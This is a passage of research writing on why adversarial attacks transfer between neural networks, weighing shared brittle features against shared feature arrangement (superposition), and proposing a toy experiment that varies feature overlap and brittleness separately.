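Networks might share an attack because they learned the same brittle feature or because they arranged their features in the same way, so checking whether attacks transfer won't distinguish the two explanations. In the toy task of Stevinson and colleagues, only 5% of attacks transferred between separately trained networks when the inputs were uncorrelated, but 98% did when correlations between the inputs pushed the networks towards the same arrangement. Gorton and Lewis likewise suggest that a new network can learn from the relabelled datasets of Ilyas and colleagues because the perturbations combine useful features that interfere with each other, though they didn't test this.

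A more direct experiment would use the same toy task and hold the width, the number of features and the clean accuracy fixed while changing two things independently:

- Overlap: set the feature directions in advance, in arrangements that interfere with the class scores to different degrees.
- Brittleness: make some of the predictive features faint enough for the attacker to overwrite, and in a control condition replace them with the same number of strong ones.

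Replacing the faint features is better than deleting them, because deletion would also leave fewer features to share the dimensions. If interference is the main cause, reducing the overlap should raise robust accuracy even if the faint features stay. If the main cause is reliance on brittle features, replacing the faint features with strong ones should raise robust accuracy even if the overlap stays the same.

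Researchers don't know a real network's features in advance, but they could penalise overlap between directions at a fixed width and then attack the network. Bereska and colleagues propose a similar experiment that would limit superposition by changing the architecture, then measure whether robustness improves.
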